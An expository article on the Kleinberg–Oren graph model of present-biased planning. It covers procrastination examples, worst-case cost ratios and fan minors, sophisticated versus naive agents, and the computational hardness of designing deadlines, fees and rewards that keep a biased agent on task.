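# The Kleinberg–Oren graph model of present-biased planning

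## How a present-biased agent moves through a graph of tasks

The Kleinberg–Oren model describes mathematically how people with present bias work through tasks that take several steps. Present bias means giving extra weight to the costs and rewards of the current step. Behavioural economists use it to explain why people put off work they sincerely intend to do and drop half-finished projects. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) turned the idea into a path-finding problem. It represents a task as a network whose points are states of progress and whose links are actions with costs. The person moves through the network towards a goal and makes a new plan at every point.

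### The parcel that always goes out tomorrow

The model grew out of a story that the economist George Akerlof told in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). While living in India, he had to post a box of clothes to the United States for his colleague Joseph Stiglitz, who had left them behind on a visit, as Surowiecki recounts in *Later* (2010). According to Rediff's *The Nobel Prize and the India connection* (2013), Akerlof expected the errand to take a workday and put it off for more than eight months. Each day something else seemed more pressing, and he resolved to send the box the next day. Akerlof argued that a long run of such decisions can lose a great deal, even though each one loses only a little.

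In Kleinberg and Oren's formal version of the story, sending the parcel has a one-time cost c in time and trouble. Each day until it is sent adds a cost x, because nobody can use the contents. The parcel must be sent by day n. Sending it on day t has a total cost of c + tx, so the best choice is day 1.

Now let the sender inflate any cost that falls today by a factor b greater than 1. On day t, sending the parcel at once feels like a cost of bc + tx, while sending it tomorrow looks like c + (t+1)x. The first exceeds the second by (b−1)c − x, so the sender waits whenever

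(b−1)c > x.

The left side is the extra perceived cost of doing the errand today, and the right side is the cost of one more day's delay. Suppose the errand costs 10, a day's delay costs 1, and b is 1.2. The extra perceived cost is 2, which is more than 1, so the sender puts off mailing the parcel. The condition doesn't depend on t, so the comparison has the same result every day. With a limit of 30 days, the sender incurs a total cost of 40 instead of 11, despite never planning to wait more than one day. When b equals 1, the left side is zero and the sender doesn't delay.

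### Discounting with β and δ

The factor b is one way to express what economists call quasi-hyperbolic, or (β, δ), discounting. A cost or reward of size c that is t ≥ 1 steps away counts today as βδᵗc, and one that falls today counts in full. δ represents ordinary impatience. It shrinks an outcome by the same proportion for each step of delay, so the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach, and δ alone never makes anyone change their mind. β, a number between 0 and 1, applies once to everything after the current step, which gives today extra weight relative to all later days.

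O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, credit this form to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and to Laibson's later work. They illustrate the reversal with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. If asked in February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the agent compares 3.5 with 4 in February and prefers 1 April. On 1 April, the agent compares 7 with 4, because only the later work is now discounted, and postpones the work to the 15th.

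Kleinberg and Oren simplify the β–δ model of discounting in three ways. First, they set δ = 1, so present bias is the only reason the agent discounts the future. Second, they treat β as a description of the agent's behavior and do not derive it from anything deeper. Their parameter b equals 1/β, because multiplying the present cost by b ranks plans the same way as multiplying all later costs and rewards by β. Third, they assume the agent is naive, meaning that it wrongly expects to follow its current plan later.

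The assumption of naivety matters a great deal, as another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday and loses 3. A naive person with β = 1/2 compares losing 3 today with half of 5 next week, and waits. The naive person waits again on the second Saturday, when the comparison is 5 against 4, and on the third, when it is 8 against 6.5, and so misses the best film.

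A sophisticated agent has the same bias but correctly predicts its own later choices. It knows it would put off the report again on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second would mean missing the film worth 13. Half of 13 is more than 5, so it will write the report on the second Saturday. Knowing this, it watches the first film and misses the second, worth 5. Self-knowledge reduces the harm from the bias here but doesn't remove it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) gives a case where self-knowledge doesn't help at all. If a job costs 1 today and somewhat less than b tomorrow, both kinds of agent wait.

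O'Donoghue and Rabin thought real people foresee their self-control problems only in part. Someone who joins a Christmas club, a savings scheme that ties money up until the holidays, must expect some difficulty saving without it. But people also keep smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower to stop tomorrow.

### One step, then a new plan

A task graph is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are states of progress, its edges are actions with costs, and it has a start s and a goal t. In the fixed-goal model the agent must reach t and tries to do so as cheaply as it can. Standing at a node, it looks at every path P from there to t and picks the one with the smallest value of

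c(e₁) + β · (c(e₂) + c(e₃) + …),

where e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the edges of P in order. It then takes the first edge only. At the next node it repeats the calculation, and the edge that was second in line now counts in full.

Akerlof's parcel example can be written as a graph with a node for each day the parcel is still at home. An edge of cost x leads from each of these nodes to the next, and an edge of cost c leads from each of them to t. The condition for delay changes slightly, to (b−1)c > bx, because the agent also incurs x in the current step, so the bias inflates that cost too.

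Kleinberg and Oren's first example has β = 1/2 and three routes from s to t. The first route goes through a and then b, with edges of cost 16, 2 and 2. The other two routes both start with an edge of cost 8 from s to c. From c, one goes through d, with edges of cost 8 and 8, and the other goes through e, with edges of cost 2 and 16.

| Path | True cost | Cost as seen from s | Remaining cost as seen from c |
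|---|---|---|---|
| s-a-b-t | 20 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 | – |
| s-c-d-t | 24 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| s-c-e-t | 26 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

At s, the agent plans to go through d and moves to c. At c, it changes its plan and goes through e instead. This route takes a total effort of 26, the most of the three routes, when 20 was possible.

This result comes from two separate mistakes. At s the agent avoids an immediate cost of 16, although almost nothing would remain afterwards. At c the order of the costs misleads it. From s, both continuations lay in the future and β discounted them equally, so the agent correctly ranked the one through d, at 16, ahead of the one through e, at 18. From c, the edge to d costs a full 8 and the edge to e only 2, while the 16 that follows e is still halved.

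An agent with β = 1 would find the route costing 20 and stay on it, so it would do neither of these things. The rest of a cheapest path is always a cheapest path from the agent's current node, so replanning never gives it a reason to switch.

### Rewards, and the option of quitting

An agent that must reach the goal t can waste effort but cannot give up. Kleinberg and Oren's reward model allows for giving up by placing a reward r at t and letting the agent stop at any node. The agent quits when the lowest perceived cost of any path to t exceeds βr. The reward counts as a future benefit even on the last edge, so the agent there compares the edge's full cost with the discounted reward. The reward affects whether the agent continues but not which path it prefers.

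A present-biased agent can abandon a path with only two edges. Suppose the first edge costs 1, the second costs 4, the reward is 7 and β = 1/2. At the start, the agent perceives a total cost of 1 + 4/2 = 3 and a reward of 7/2 = 3.5, so it sets out. After the first edge, it faces the full cost of 4 for a reward it still values at 3.5, so it quits. It has incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward, while a consistent agent would have finished with a net gain of 7 − 5 = 2.

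The biased agent never starts if the reward is below 6, finishes if it is at least 8, and starts but then gives up if it is in between. Giving up partway is the worst outcome, so raising the reward from 5.5 to 7 would leave this agent worse off. A sophisticated agent offered 7 would not start, because it would foresee giving up at the second step. It would avoid wasting 1 on the first step, but would also miss the net gain of 2 from finishing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent that correctly predicts its own choices never begins a task it will later abandon.

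### A deadline that gets the student through

In Kleinberg and Oren's most elaborate opening example, a student must complete two small projects by the end of a three-week course, in whichever weeks she likes. The cost of a week is 1 if she does no project, because she still attends class, 4 if she does one, and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16 to her and her β is 1/2, so she continues as long as the perceived cost is at most 8. Each node of the graph records how many weeks have passed and how many projects she has done.

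At the start she prefers to take the first week off and do one project in each of the other two weeks. This plan has a perceived cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, compared with 6 for doing both projects in a single later week. She therefore does no project in the first week, which is sensible because the plan's true cost is 9 and no other plan has a lower true cost.

She goes wrong in the second week. Keeping to the plan now appears to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both projects to the last week appears to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she puts them off. In the third week she faces a cost of 9 against a perceived reward of 8, so she drops out and gets no reward for the two weeks of class she attended.

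The instructor can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of week two. This rule deletes one node from the graph, the one for two weeks gone and no projects done. The student's first week is unchanged. In the second week, she can no longer put off both projects, and her best remaining option is to do one now and one later, at a perceived cost of 6. She does the first project. In the third week, the second project costs 4 and she values the reward at 8, so she finishes. Her total cost is 9, the minimum possible.

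The deadline could not have helped a consistent student. She always carries out the lowest-cost plan available, or declines if even that costs more than the reward. Deleting nodes or edges can only remove plans, so it cannot lower the minimum cost. This argument fails for a biased agent because the path it follows need not be the lowest-cost one, and a deletion may remove the branch that would have led it onto a higher-cost path. In the earlier example with three routes, deleting the edge from c to e would reduce the agent's total cost from 26 to 24, and deleting c would reduce it to 20.

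The experimental evidence that deadlines do this for real people is mixed. *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010) found that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a lengthy task. Not every deadline helps in the graph model, either. If the course were worth only 12.5 to the student, she would still finish it with a deadline in week two, but she would not start it with a deadline in week one, because she would see a cost of 6.5 against a reward that feels like 6.25.

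### What the graph adds, and what it leaves out

Economists had described all of these effects before 2014, but they had used separate, sometimes intricate models for procrastination, abandonment and useful deadlines. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) describes the literature as lacking a unifying framework until Kleinberg and Oren supplied one. Their model produces each effect by changing only the graph, while the agent follows the same rule throughout.

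Representing tasks as graphs gives a well-defined way to ask which situation leads a present-biased person to waste the most effort. One can take all task graphs with a given number of nodes and ask in which of them the agent's path takes the most effort relative to the path that takes the least. Without graphs, it is hard to see how anybody could search through all possible situations, or even say what they are. A theorem about every task graph also covers the parcel, the course, and any other task that fits the form.

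The model can represent a wide range of tasks, but it includes little psychology. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) still use the 2014 decision and quitting rules in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, and they acknowledge that the model does not capture everything psychologists know about inconsistent behaviour.

The model's largest omission is probably uncertainty. The agent knows the whole graph and every cost in advance, so abandoning a plan is always a sign of bias. Kleinberg and Oren deliberately exclude cases like that of a person who joins a gym and then breaks a leg. In practice, a consistent person may also depart from a plan because they have learned something new, and an observer may be unable to distinguish this from bias. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives an example in which the cost of a task varies randomly from one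 period to the next. A consistent agent finishes at almost exactly the same times as an agent with β = 0.7 whose costs follow a different distribution.

The basic agent also does not learn. On the two-hundredth morning it is as sure as on the first that the parcel will go out tomorrow. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, found the resulting prediction too stark, since a person in Akerlof's position either does not delay at all or delays until the last possible day. In their version the agent draws a new b at every step. In one example, the cost of a student's homework doubles with each day of delay, and b is 1 with probability one third and 3 otherwise. The student does the work on the first day that b is 1, which is on average the third day if the deadline is far enough off. This pattern of delay is more believable, but it comes from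 chance, since the draws are independent and the student learns nothing from past delays.

The basic agent ignores past costs, so the student who drops out in week three doesn't consider the two weeks she has already put in. Many people would. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) lists a later extension by Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan to agents with sunk-cost bias, the tendency to let past costs affect future plans.

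Kleinberg and colleagues studied two other kinds of agent in the same graphs. Sophisticated agents know their true b, while partially naive agents know they are biased but have the wrong value for b. The naive agent of the original model believes its b is 1. Most people presumably fall between the naive and the fully sophisticated agent.

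## How much more a present-biased agent can pay

The cost ratio is the true cost of the path the agent takes divided by the cost of the cheapest path. It is 1 when the agent takes a cheapest path. The ratio is 26/20, or 1.3, in the earlier graph with three routes, and 40/11, or about 3.6, for the parcel that stays at home until day 30. Kleinberg and Oren asked how large this ratio can become in the fixed-goal model, where the agent must finish.

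### A job that grows with every delay

The parcel's ratio is modest because each day of delay adds the same small amount. The ratio can be much larger when delay raises the cost of the job itself. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, the agent starts at v₀ in a chain of nodes v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. The agent waits by moving to the next node, which costs nothing. Finishing from vⱼ costs μʲ, where 1 < μ < b, so the job costs 1 at the start, μ after one delay and μ² after two.

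At vⱼ, finishing now costs the full μʲ. Waiting one step and then finishing has a perceived cost of βμʲ⁺¹, which is μ/b times as much. Since μ is less than b, the agent waits. The ratio μ/b is the same at every node, so the agent keeps waiting until the end of the chain.

With β = 1/2 and μ = 1.5, the agent first compares a cost of 1 for acting now with a perceived cost of 0.75 for waiting. After one delay, it compares 1.5 with 1.125. Each delay seems to cut the cost by a quarter. But the job actually costs 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, after ten delays and about 3,300 after twenty. A weaker bias slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With β = 0.9 and μ = 1.1, the cost is about 2.6 after ten delays and about 117 after fifty.

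### The upper limit

Let d(v) be the true cost of the cheapest path from v to t. Suppose the agent at v takes an edge of cost c to a node u. It could have set out on the cheapest path instead, and the perceived cost of that path is at most d(v), because β only shrinks costs. The agent preferred its own choice, so

c + β·d(u) ≤ d(v), which means d(u) ≤ b·(d(v) − c).

The remaining distance can therefore grow by at most a factor of b in one step, and by less if the step has any cost.

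This also limits the total cost. The agent's last edge costs no more than the cheapest remaining path. Now suppose its cost from u onwards is at most R·d(u), where R ≥ 1. Its cost from v is then at most c + R·d(u) ≤ c + Rb·(d(v) − c) ≤ Rb·d(v), so each step before the last multiplies the possible ratio by at most b. A path in a graph with n nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so the cost ratio is at most bⁿ⁻².

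The chain with ten delays has 12 nodes, counting t. With b = 2, no graph of that size can have a ratio above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. On the chain, setting μ = 1.5 gives a ratio of 58, and moving μ closer to 2 brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 1,024.

### Huge losses require a fan

The chain is an example of a fan, which is a path plus one extra node, the hub, joined to every node on the path. Here the hub is t. A k-fan has k nodes on its path. Kleinberg and Oren proved that every task graph with an exponentially large cost ratio contains a large fan, though other parts of the graph may obscure it.

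Their theorem uses graph minors, with the edges treated as undirected. A graph H contains a graph K as a minor if one can turn H into K by deleting nodes and edges and merging connected groups of nodes. Each node of K then corresponds to a connected group of nodes in H. These groups do not overlap, and if an edge joins two nodes in K, some edge in H joins their groups.

The theorem is that for every λ > 1 there are n₀ and ε > 0 such that every graph with n ≥ n₀ nodes and a cost ratio above λⁿ contains a k-fan minor with k ≥ εn. With b = 2 and λ = 1.5, ε can be any positive number below log₂ 1.5, which is about 0.58. If such a graph is large enough, the fan's path has more than half as many nodes as the graph.

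The proof starts by scaling the costs so that d(s) = 1. Each node v then has a rank based on d(v), its distance to t. The rank is 0 if d(v) ≤ 1 and otherwise the base-b logarithm of d(v), rounded up. Because the distance grows by at most a factor of b with each step along the agent's path, the rank rises by at most 1.

The path must also reach a high rank. It has fewer than n edges, so if its total cost exceeds λⁿ, at least one edge costs more than λⁿ/n. The agent never takes an edge that costs more than the distance from its current node to t. The node v at the start of the expensive edge is therefore more than λⁿ/n from t, and its rank k is at least εn once n is large. The agent begins at rank 0 and climbs one rank at a time, so it passes through every rank from 0 to k on its way to v.

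For each rank j, let xⱼ be the last node of that rank on the agent's path from s to v. Every node between xⱼ and v has a higher rank, since otherwise the agent would have to pass through rank j again to reach v. The distance to t never increases along the shortest route from xⱼ to t, so this route contains no node of rank above j and cannot meet the later part of the agent's path. It cannot meet the earlier part either, because that would create a cycle and task graphs are acyclic. The route therefore meets the path from s to v only at xⱼ.

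We can now get the fan by merging nodes. We cut the path from s to v into k + 1 stretches, each containing one xⱼ, and shrink each stretch to a single node. These nodes form the fan's path. The cheapest routes, without their starting nodes, all end at t, so they form one connected group, which we shrink to make the hub. Every stretch has an edge to the hub, so the result is a fan with k + 1 nodes on its path.

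This argument works only for large graphs, and its bound isn't tight. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) proved an exact version, in which any graph with a cost ratio above bᵏ⁻² has a k-fan minor, regardless of its number of nodes. With β = 1/2, a task graph with a million nodes but no 5-fan minor has a cost ratio of at most 8. The bound bᵏ⁻² can't be lowered, because a (k−1)-fan with suitable costs reaches it.

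Tang and colleagues found the exact limit by tracking where each cheapest route leaves the agent's path and where it rejoins it. If m cheapest routes have left the path before a given edge and not yet rejoined it, the bias can inflate that edge's contribution to the ratio by a factor of at most bᵐ. If m reached k − 1 at any edge, those routes would form a k-fan minor. The effects of mistakes therefore multiply only when the mistakes overlap. If each cheapest route rejoins the path before the next one leaves it, the ratio is at most b, however many mistakes the agent makes.

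### A fan alone is not enough

The converse of the theorem is false. The parcel graph is a fan, but its cost ratio grows only in proportion to the number of days. The ratio depends on the edge costs as well as the graph's shape. Suppose β = 1/2 and the cost of finishing starts at 1 and triples with each delay. The agent perceives the cost of finishing at the next step as 1.5, so it finishes at once. Losses are largest when the cost grows as fast as it can while the agent still prefers to wait.

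The direction of the edges also matters, but graph minors are defined without regard to it. If a path ends at t and s has an edge to every node on it, the graph is a fan with s as its hub. But the agent's only real choice is where to join the path, so its cost ratio never exceeds b, however long the path is.

Gravin and colleagues showed that the cost ratio is at most the number of steps, and so not exponential, if the minimum cost of finishing never rises above its initial value. This holds because the agent never takes an edge that costs more than the minimum cost of finishing from its current node. Their example is a runner training for a marathon, who loses fitness by skipping sessions but never falls below her starting level.

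### A bias that changes from day to day

Gravin and colleagues mainly study an agent that draws a new b at every step, so they compare the agent's expected cost with the minimum cost. In their homework example, the student's b is 3 on two days in three. The student delays only briefly on average, but the expected cost still grows exponentially. The chance of delaying i times is (2/3)ⁱ and the cost after i delays is 2ⁱ, so their product is (4/3)ⁱ. If the deadline allows ten delays, fewer than 2% of students use all ten, but each of those students incurs a cost of 1,024, and the expected cost across all students is about 35.

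The same reasoning shows which patterns of bias are dangerous. Suppose the cost of finishing is multiplied by μ at each delay. The agent waits only when it draws a b above μ, so each step multiplies the expected cost still outstanding by μ times the probability of such a draw. Let z be the largest value this product can take for any μ. Gravin and colleagues proved that over n steps the ratio is at most

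1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹.

If z is less than 1, this sum stays below 1/(1 − z) however long the task lasts, so the loss is bounded by a constant. If z equals 1, the ratio is at most n. If z is greater than 1, the ratio grows exponentially for some tasks.

When b is spread evenly between 1 and 2, z is exactly 1. Widening the range to between 1 and 3 raises z to 1.125, which is enough for exponential loss. If b follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, with draws below 1 counted as 1, then z is about 0.51 and the ratio never exceeds 2.03. In the homework example z is 2, so having no bias on one day in three isn't enough to protect the student. For that, days with b = 3 would have to make up less than a third of the total.

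For any distribution of b, the worst task is again a fan in which the agent can finish at a rising cost or wait for free. The proof treats b as a buyer's private value for an item, and the factor by which waiting multiplies the remaining cost as the item's price. It then applies Roger Myerson's 1981 result that a seller facing one such buyer does best with a single fixed price.

A varying bias does much less harm when waiting never raises the cost of the rest of the task. Suppose a skier can buy skis for 1 or rent them for 0.1 each weekend. With b fixed at 3, the skier rents every time and pays 3 over a season of 30 weekends. With the b of the homework example, the skier buys after two rentals on average, for an expected cost of about 1.2, and a longer season wouldn't raise it. Gravin and colleagues proved that a constant bounds the ratio in all tasks of this type, provided that b is close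 to 1 often enough.

### Agents that know their own bias

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent avoids the exponential loss, because its cost ratio is at most b on task graphs of any size.

The proof works backwards from t. Let S(v) be the true cost that the agent will incur from v. Suppose it takes an edge of cost c to u, while the cheapest path starts with an edge of cost c′ to w. If the limit holds at w, then

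S(v) = c + S(u) ≤ bc + S(u) ≤ bc′ + S(w) ≤ bc′ + b·d(w) = b·d(v).

The second inequality holds because the agent chose u over w knowing what each would actually lead to, and its only error was to inflate the cost of the current step. The bound is tight because a job that costs 1 today and slightly less than b tomorrow brings the ratio arbitrarily close to b.

On the chain with β = 1/2, μ = 1.5 and ten possible delays, a sophisticated agent reasons backward from the end. It would have to finish at v₁₀, and at v₉ it would wait. At v₈ it would therefore compare finishing now, at a perceived cost of 2 × 1.5⁸, with waiting until v₁₀, at 2.25 × 1.5⁸, and would finish. This pattern repeats every two steps back to v₀, so the agent finishes at once and pays 1, while the naive agent pays about 58.

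A sophisticated agent can still incur a higher total cost than a naive one. Let b = 2 and suppose an agent has two options. The first costs 100 now and leaves a small job that costs 1 at the next step or 1.9 at the step after. The second costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects to do the small job at the next step, so it compares 200 + 1 = 201 with 201.8 and chooses the first option. It then puts off the small job, for a total cost of 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees that delay, so it compares 200 + 1.9 = 201.9 with 201.8 and chooses the second option. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the ratio of the sophisticated agent's cost to the naive agent's can come arbitrarily close to b.

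The guarantee also depends on the agent not underestimating its bias. Kleinberg and colleagues consider partially naive agents, which have bias b but believe it is b′. If b′ is higher than b, the cost ratio is at most b′. If b′ is even slightly lower than b, the ratio can be exponential, as it is for a fully naive agent. For example, suppose b = 2, b′ = 1.9 and the cost of finishing grows by a factor of 1.95 at each step along a chain. At every node, the agent believes it will finish at the next one, and after ten delays its cost is about 795. An agent that knew its b was 2 would have a cost of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that most people do underestimate their bias.

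The ranking of the two agents reverses when the task is to collect rewards. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by half at each step, up to ten times, and b = 2. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the prize at the next step, so it takes 1 immediately. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait for the full 58, but takes the prize one step early, when it is about 38. In general, a naive agent collects at least 1/b of the largest possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may collect only an exponentially small share.

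### When earlier work keeps its value

In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fedor Fomin, Pierre Fraigniaud and Petr Golovach studied tasks in which a naive agent builds a solution piece by piece. For example, a reader may want to learn a list of topics from the set of books with the lowest total cost. At each step the reader chooses the plan with the lowest perceived cost, reads the lowest-cost book in it and plans again.

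In these tasks the cost ratio after k steps is at most k. Books already read never make the remaining topics more expensive to cover, so finishing the list never costs more than starting from scratch. This is Gravin and colleagues' condition again, and it rules out exponential growth in the cost ratio.

The loss can still be large. Suppose there are 30 topics, a booklet on any one topic costs 1, and a textbook covering all the topics not yet learned always costs 3. With β = 1/2, reading a booklet now and the textbook next seems to cost 2.5, so the reader starts with a booklet. The reader makes the same choice each time and ends up reading 30 booklets, at ten times the cost of the textbook. Fomin and co-authors proved that any task of this kind with a large cost ratio contains this pattern of small steps and one postponed large step.

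The limits also depend on the problem. If each book covers at most d topics and costs are whole numbers, the ratio is at most d times the optimal cost, OPT. In the related hitting-set problem, the agent must pick at least one item from each set in a collection, where every set has d items. The proven limit for that problem is d!·(OPT/β)ᵈ, which is far larger. Both are upper limits, so they don't show that agents do worse at hitting sets.

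Fomin and co-authors also allowed β to exceed 1, so that the agent gives the future too much weight. The worst cases for a naive agent are as follows.

| | Minimising cost | Maximising reward |
|---|---|---|
| β < 1 | no limit | at most 1/β |
| β > 1 | at most β | at most βᶜ, where c is the reward collected |

For rewards, the ratio is the best possible total divided by what the agent collects. An example shows how the loss can be as large as the exponential entry for β > 1 indicates. Suppose an agent with β = 2 can take a prize of 1,024 now, or take 1 now and keep the option of taking a prize half as large later. The agent values the second option at 1 + 2 × 512 = 1,025, so it takes the 1. It makes the same choice each time the prize halves, and ends with a total of 11 instead of 1,024.

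When β is below 1, the large extra costs come from changing plans. Fomin and co-authors showed that if the agent may choose only items that were already in its earlier plans, its cost ratio is at most b. This is because the perceived cost of its first plan is no higher than the true optimum, and a plan's true cost is at most b times its perceived cost.

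## Changing the task so that the agent finishes

In the reward model, the simplest way to stop an agent from quitting is to raise the reward at t. The smallest reward that works is the highest perceived cost the agent meets on its path, divided by β. For the student in the three-week course, that cost is 9, so the course would have to be worth 18 to her. With the deadline in week two, her highest perceived cost is 6, so a value of 12 is enough.

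A designer who can't raise the reward may still be able to delete parts of the task, as the instructor did. Kleinberg and Oren call the remaining graph a motivating subgraph if the given reward is enough to get the agent to the goal.

### A route the agent needs but never takes

Kleinberg and Oren showed that a single path may not be the best subgraph a designer can leave. In any motivating subgraph the agent follows some path to t, but that path may not be motivating on its own, even with nothing to distract the agent from it.

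Suppose β = 1/2 and the reward is 52, so the agent continues while the perceived cost is at most 26. An edge of cost 11 leads from s to a. From a, the agent can go through b, with edges of cost 26 and 2, or through c, with edges of cost 8 and 24.

| Route | True cost | As seen from s | As seen from a | Last edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-a-b-t | 39 | 11 + 14 = 25 | 26 + 1 = 27 | 2 |
| s-a-c-t | 43 | 11 + 16 = 27 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 24 |

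The agent sets out but gives up at a if only the route through b exists, and it never starts if only the route through c exists. With both routes, it sets out for b, finds at a that the reward is too small to continue that way, switches to c and finishes. Deleting any edge would break one of the two routes, so the agent finishes only in the whole graph. It would need a reward of 54 to finish with either route alone, but needs only 50 with both.

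Kleinberg and Oren give two readings of such a graph. In the first, the designer deceives the agent by offering a plan that the agent will later drop. In the second, nobody is to blame. Someone takes up the violin only because they wrongly believe they will put in the work to become a concert violinist. When the serious practice is due, they find it too much, but they keep playing as an amateur and get real value from it.

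The second reading fits the numbers here, since the agent gains 52 − 43 = 9. It would gain nothing if it had only the route through c, and would lose 11 if it had only the route through b. The definition of a motivating subgraph doesn't guarantee a gain, though. It requires only that the agent reach t, and the total cost of the agent's path may exceed the reward.

### What a minimal motivating subgraph looks like

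A motivating subgraph is minimal if no smaller part of it is motivating. Kleinberg and Oren proved that a minimal motivating subgraph must be sparse. Let P be the path the agent takes in it. Every edge outside P lies on a bypass, a route that leaves P at one node and rejoins it at another without touching it in between. Every node also has at most one outgoing edge outside P. In the example, P is s-a-c-t and the only bypass is a-b-t.

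This is because an edge matters only if the agent takes it or at some point plans to take it. Every plan starts at a node on P and ends at t, which is also on P, so it contains only edges that lie on P or on a bypass. Suppose some node has two outgoing edges off P. From any earlier node, both are future costs, which β shrinks equally, so of the two the agent only ever plans to use the one with the cheaper route to t. If the agent reaches the node, it takes the edge on P. The edge with the more expensive route is therefore in no plan. Deleting it does not change what the agent does, because the agent's chosen plans remain available and no other plan becomes cheaper.

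A minimal motivating subgraph with 100 nodes thus has fewer than 200 edges, while a task graph of that size can have 4,950. The theorem doesn't specify which edges to keep.

### Why the right deletions are hard to find

The designer can easily check whether a given subgraph works by simulating the agent, but a graph with m edges has 2ᵐ sets of edges to check. Tang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a motivating subgraph exists is NP-complete, and Albers and Kraft (2016) proved it independently in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*. No efficient algorithm can solve the problem in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is easy when β = 1, because the designer only needs to compare the cost of a cheapest path with the reward.

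The difficulty comes from the routes that the agent plans to take but doesn't. In Albers and Kraft's proof, the agent must walk along a main path past a series of exits, continuing past each one because it plans to leave at the next. The agent quits if the next exit's cost is too high. If the cost is too low, it takes that exit on arrival and later meets an edge it refuses to cross. The designer must therefore give every exit route exactly the right cost. In their graph, this requires connecting many pairs of nodes by routes that never meet, which is an NP-complete problem.

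Albers and Kraft also looked for the smallest reward for which some motivating subgraph exists. Their algorithm finds a reward at most 1 + √n times the smallest possible one, where n is the number of nodes, and it always leaves the agent a single path. It uses one of two methods, depending on β:

- If β is above 1/√n, it keeps a cheapest path. The perceived cost on this path never exceeds its true cost d, so a reward of d/β is enough. No subgraph works for a reward below d, because the agent at s always sees a cost of at least βd. The result is at most 1/β times the minimum.
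- If β is 1/√n or less, the agent hardly notices anything beyond the next edge. The algorithm keeps the path whose most expensive edge is as cheap as possible, and the result is at most 1 + βn times the minimum.

They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of √n/4 or less unless P = NP, and later papers give the limit as √n/3. For a graph with 900 nodes, the algorithm guarantees a factor of 31, and the √n/3 limit is 10.

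Large factors arise only when the bias is extreme. A factor of 10, for example, can arise only if β is 1/10 or less. For an agent with β = 1/2, the minimum-cost path never requires more than twice the smallest sufficient reward, however large the graph. In the example with two routes, it requires a reward of 54 instead of 50.

### Fees instead of prohibitions

Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, let the designer add fees to the costs of edges instead of deleting the edges. Fees can do everything that deletions can, since a fee larger than the reward has the same effect as a deletion. They can also reduce the required reward further than deletions can, by a factor of up to 1/β.

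With β = 1/2, one of their constructions can have a path of 1,600 small steps that cost 0.005 each, or 8 in all. Every node on the path has a free exit to a node w, and an edge of cost 2 leads from w to t. The agent perceives a cost of 1 for leaving at once and 1.005 for leaving after one more step, so it leaves at once. At w it faces the full cost of 2, so it finishes only if the reward is at least 4. No set of deletions can lower this reward.

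Suppose the designer adds a cost of 0.1 to every exit. The agent perceives a cost of 1.1 for leaving at once, but only 0.005 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.055 for leaving after one more step. It always plans to leave at the next node, so it walks the entire path, and a reward of 2.2 is enough to keep it going.

The agent never pays a fee, but it spends 8 to earn 2.2. With no fees and a reward of 4, it would have spent only 2. The fees make the agent procrastinate, which lets the designer offer a smaller reward. Albers and Kraft judge a scheme by how small that reward can be, and on that measure the fees are nearly twice as good.

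Fees are also easier to design than deletions. If the designer knows which path the agent should follow, an algorithm can work backwards from t and put a fee on each edge that leaves the path, just large enough to make leaving look worse than staying. The agent then stays on the path and never pays a fee. Deletions remain hard to choose even when the designer knows the path.

Choosing the path is still NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of 1.08192 or less unless P = NP. But Albers and Kraft found an efficient algorithm that comes within a factor of 2 of the smallest reward. It computes the perceived cost of setting out along each edge when there are no fees, then picks the path with the lowest maximum perceived cost, ρ. Fees can only raise perceived costs, so no scheme works for a reward below ρ/β. The algorithm then sets fees that at most double the cheapest remaining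 cost from any node, and a reward of 2ρ/β keeps the agent going.

### Rewards along the way

A designer can also place rewards at intermediate nodes. Tang and colleagues proved that minimising the total value of these rewards is NP-hard. This holds whether the designer may place rewards anywhere or only where the agent will collect them, and also when negative rewards are allowed.

However, a reward that the agent never collects costs the designer nothing. Kleinberg and Oren warned that this allows "exploitive" schemes, which motivate the agent with rewards it will never reach. In an example from Albers and Kraft, a girl called Alice has a β of 1/3. Her parents offer her 10 euros if she washes the car, at a cost of 1 to her, and then cleans her room, at a cost of 6. At the start, she perceives the costs minus the reward as 1 + (6 − 10)/3 = −1/3, a small gain, so she washes the car. Cleaning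 the room now costs her the full 6, but she values the reward at only 3.33, so she stops. Her parents get a clean car for nothing, when they would have had to offer 3 euros for the car alone.

The parents don't have to lie, since they would pay if Alice cleaned her room, and a consistent child would do both jobs and gain 3 overall. The scheme works only because Alice fails to predict her own choice.

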